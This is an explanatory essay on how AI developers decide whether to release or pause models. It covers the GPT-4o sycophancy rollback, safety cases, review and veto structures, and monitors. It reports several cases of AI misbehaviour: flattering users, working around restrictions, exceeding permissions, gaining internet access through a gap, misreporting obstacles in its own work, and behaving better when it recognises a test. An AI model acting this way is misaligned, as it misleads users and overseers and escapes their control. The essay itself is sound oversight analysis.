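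OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' vague doubts, despite the favourable results. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call". Testers are often wrong too, so it is worth asking how much weight their doubts deserved. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is

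(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 31%

If users like flattering updates as much as sound ones, a good A/B result doesn't reduce the 31% chance of a fault. That chance may not justify cancelling an update, but it easily justifies waiting a week while someone finds out what is bothering the testers.

Monitoring worked much better. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. The quick response limited the damage, but it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's bad advice.

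OpenAI then changed its launch review, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

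OpenAI's written safety rules had not covered the problem either. Nine days before the launch, it had published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which set out how it would prepare for severe harm from its most capable models. It tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. OpenAI was right to set thresholds for these risks in advance, since they are more dangerous than flattery, but the thresholds did not apply to a model that encouraged people to act on their worst impulses.

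### A pause during internal use

In 2026 OpenAI found a different problem before it reached the public. The company had trained a model to work by itself on hard problems for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Some employees were using it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result its user would not have approved.

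OpenAI's existing tests had missed this, so it paused internal use. Engineers turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviewed a whole sequence of actions and could pause the work. When they replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones the safeguards missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

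The replay was a sensible check, but it showed little about other kinds of failure because the engineers had designed the safeguards with the replayed failures in mind. The weeks of renewed use are better evidence about other failures, although that evidence depends on the monitor detecting what went wrong. OpenAI's decision to restore only limited access is proportionate to the evidence.

That same July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run while it trained at a smaller scale and gathered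 more evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI was applying gradual rollout to training, which can itself cause harm before a model is released.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September, *GPT-6 Astra* introduced OpenAI's next flagship model and described it as the company's most aligned, meaning the one that most reliably does what people intend. As evidence, OpenAI cited a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test measures how often a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

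This looks like a large improvement on an important problem. Still, OpenAI wrote the test after it knew about the failure, so a perfect score may be better evidence about that failure than about the next one. By the formula used earlier for driverless cars, 100 cases without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day would fail often.

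Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

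OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling the release, but this was an easier decision than the one about GPT-4o. The company's own tests had shown the problem getting worse, so the staff who wanted to wait didn't have to rely on intuition. OpenAI also already had a better-behaved model on sale. The cancellation is good evidence that the company will act on bad scores from its own tests, but weaker evidence that it will act on vague doubts when the scores are good.

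In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that both behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published safety report, covers this in a section on "blocker deception". The fault resembles the dishonesty that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. It may have been milder in the new models, or OpenAI may have judged that their safeguards were good enough. A reader would need comparable scores and the pass mark to judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard in both cases.

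GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, the measured rate is 5%. If a later version recognizes 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, even though its behavior in use hasn't changed. thezvi therefore argues that similar scores on tests of this kind mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, since models can recognize a test and behave the same way anyway, but a builder can't assume that they do.

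### How a safety case works

Test scores alone can't settle whether to release a system. Someone has to explain why the scores justify a release, and a safety case, like the one Waymo writes for its taxis, requires that explanation in writing. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as a way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

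A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. It then gives an argument for why certain facts would make the claim true, and evidence for those facts. Reviewers look for ways the claim could be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use to show that its AI won't cause a catastrophe into four kinds. The developer can argue that the system can't cause one, that outside controls would stop it, or that it could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. A weak model's failure at dangerous tasks supports the first argument, but once a stronger model succeeds at them, the developer needs evidence about its controls or the model's behaviour instead.

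In a short safety case for an update like GPT-4o's, the team might claim that, in each of the main ways people use the model, it endorses a false belief or harmful plan in fewer than 5% of conversations in which the user proposes one. The team argues that a model that rarely does this in realistic test conversations will rarely do it in use. As evidence, the team runs 1,000 such conversations, and graders find that the model endorsed the user's mistake in 32 of them. That is 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%, so the claim appears to hold.

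Reviewers then try to break the argument.

| How the argument could fail | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model is much worse in one kind of conversation | Separate the results by use |
| It gives in after many messages | Repeat the test with long conversations |
| Its memory of the user makes it more agreeable | Repeat the test with memory on |
| The graders like flattery too | Have other graders recheck a sample |
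| The model recognizes the test | Compare the results with real conversations |

Suppose checking each use separately shows that the model endorsed mistakes in 9 of 100 conversations about personal problems and 23 of 900 about everything else. The 9% rate for personal problems makes the claim false for one of the main uses. The overall average hid this because personal conversations made up only a tenth of the test. If they made up half of real use, the overall rate would be 5.8%.

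Retraining the model and testing it on new conversations is better than narrowing the claim to exclude personal problems, because people would still ask about those problems. OpenAI said it had not fully appreciated how many users sought deeply personal advice. The test conversations should be new because the retrained model may have learned only the ones it was trained on. The testers' unease would also go in the table as an open problem that somebody had to resolve before launch, even if the A/B results were good.

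### What OpenAI proposed

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI aspires to eventually make these documents full safety cases, but says they may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. New abilities can appear as a model improves, so an argument that one model is safe may not hold for the next.

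The proposal came soon after another incident, on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Under the guidelines, a developer would explain how it trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, keeping records that nobody can alter, and limiting how often a model may detect that it is being tested before work stops. Staff would also write down dissenting views, for instance by imagining that the training run had gone badly wrong and explaining why.

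IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and that each should be able to veto the run. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge would answer for the safety case and any incidents. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time.

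These are good rules, especially the automatic pause, because someone who wants training to continue has to act. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, and GPT-4o's testers had raised their doubts at the release stage. thezvi also objects that the plan doesn't clearly count an attempt to break the rules as an incident if the safeguards stop it. He has a point, because a builder learns something important about a model that tries to escape its restrictions ten times, even if every attempt fails and no harm occurs.

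OpenAI had started using safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more tools and people, the company relies more on the model's behaviour, so it needs stronger evidence about that behaviour before each step.

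### Is self-assessment worth anything?

A critic could object that all this leaves the company judging itself while its rivals move ahead quickly, and OpenAI's own policy partly supports that objection. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would still keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. But the rule would be stronger if it didn't depend on what the least careful company does.

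Competition can lead a builder to release a model too early even if it estimates the risk honestly. Suppose launching a month early would earn a company $100 million, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a fault that would cause $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so the company should wait. But if it would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $20 million, and it makes money on average by launching early. A law that made the company pay for more of the harm would change that calculation, and so would a standard that made its competitors wait too, but a better safety case would not.

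OpenAI's leaders have made a similar argument. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared standards that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they presented OpenAI's own pause as a disadvantage to the company, since it couldn't know whether other laboratories were being as careful. They didn't settle who would enforce the standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Competition evidently doesn't prevent every delay, but two companies pausing for a few weeks is much weaker than a standard that binds every company.

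The best argument for self-assessment is that only the builder can see everything. OpenAI's employees saw the long-running model misbehave during internal use, before any customer could have reported it, and its testers talked to the GPT-4o update before launch. Even the outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November have less access than Altman promised, according to researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A regulator that ignored the builder's assessment would miss much of the most useful evidence.

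But access helps only if the builder wants to find problems and tells others about them. OpenAI had all the access it needed in April 2025 and still launched the update. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published measurements of how well its models predict text, which it offered as a basis for a common standard, come from internal code that outsiders can't check. Self-assessment is therefore much more useful as evidence for others to examine than as the final decision on whether a company may profit from a launch.

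### Making the builder's judgement more credible

Before it sees the results, a builder can bind itself by writing down the test, the pass mark and what will happen if the model fails, as the MASAI researchers did with their margin. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does some of this. Models with "High" capability in a tracked area need adequate safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability need them during development as well. Criteria for behaviour are harder to write, but a company could decide, for example, not to release a model that is less honest about its work than the one it replaces. It could still make an exception, but it would have to explain why, and outsiders could compare the explanation with the rule.

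Criteria can't cover problems that nobody expected, so people who notice something odd also need a way to stop a launch. Suppose each of three reviewers spots half of all dangerous runs. If they judge independently and each has a veto, together they stop 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, of them. If they all rely on the same optimistic summary, they may catch little more than half. Independent vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly stops one in ten, together they stop about 27%. That seems acceptable when a mistake could do lasting damage and a wrongly stopped run can restart after a few days' work.

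Who can veto a release also matters. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. But it was testers who sensed a problem with GPT-4o, and a veto for senior leaders would have helped only if the testers' doubts had reached them in full. A company could let any tester delay a release by a few days while someone outside the product team investigates and replies in writing. The tester wouldn't have to prove that the model was unsafe.

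Finally, builders can publicly explain why they reversed a release. OpenAI's first account of the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, but didn't mention the testers. Three days later, OpenAI disclosed in a longer account that it had heard the testers' doubts and launched anyway. The software developer Simon Willison called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The second account is more believable because it is more embarrassing to OpenAI and because other builders can use it to check for the same mistake.

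Published reversals are still a selected sample. If a company reports three, readers can't tell whether it cancelled three of four bad releases or three of 30. The company could report every launch review in a year, including how many models it approved, delayed or rejected, how often someone dissented, and how often the dissenter was right. If dissenters were right about a third of the time, as in the GPT-4o example, a company that always overruled them would have to justify doing so.
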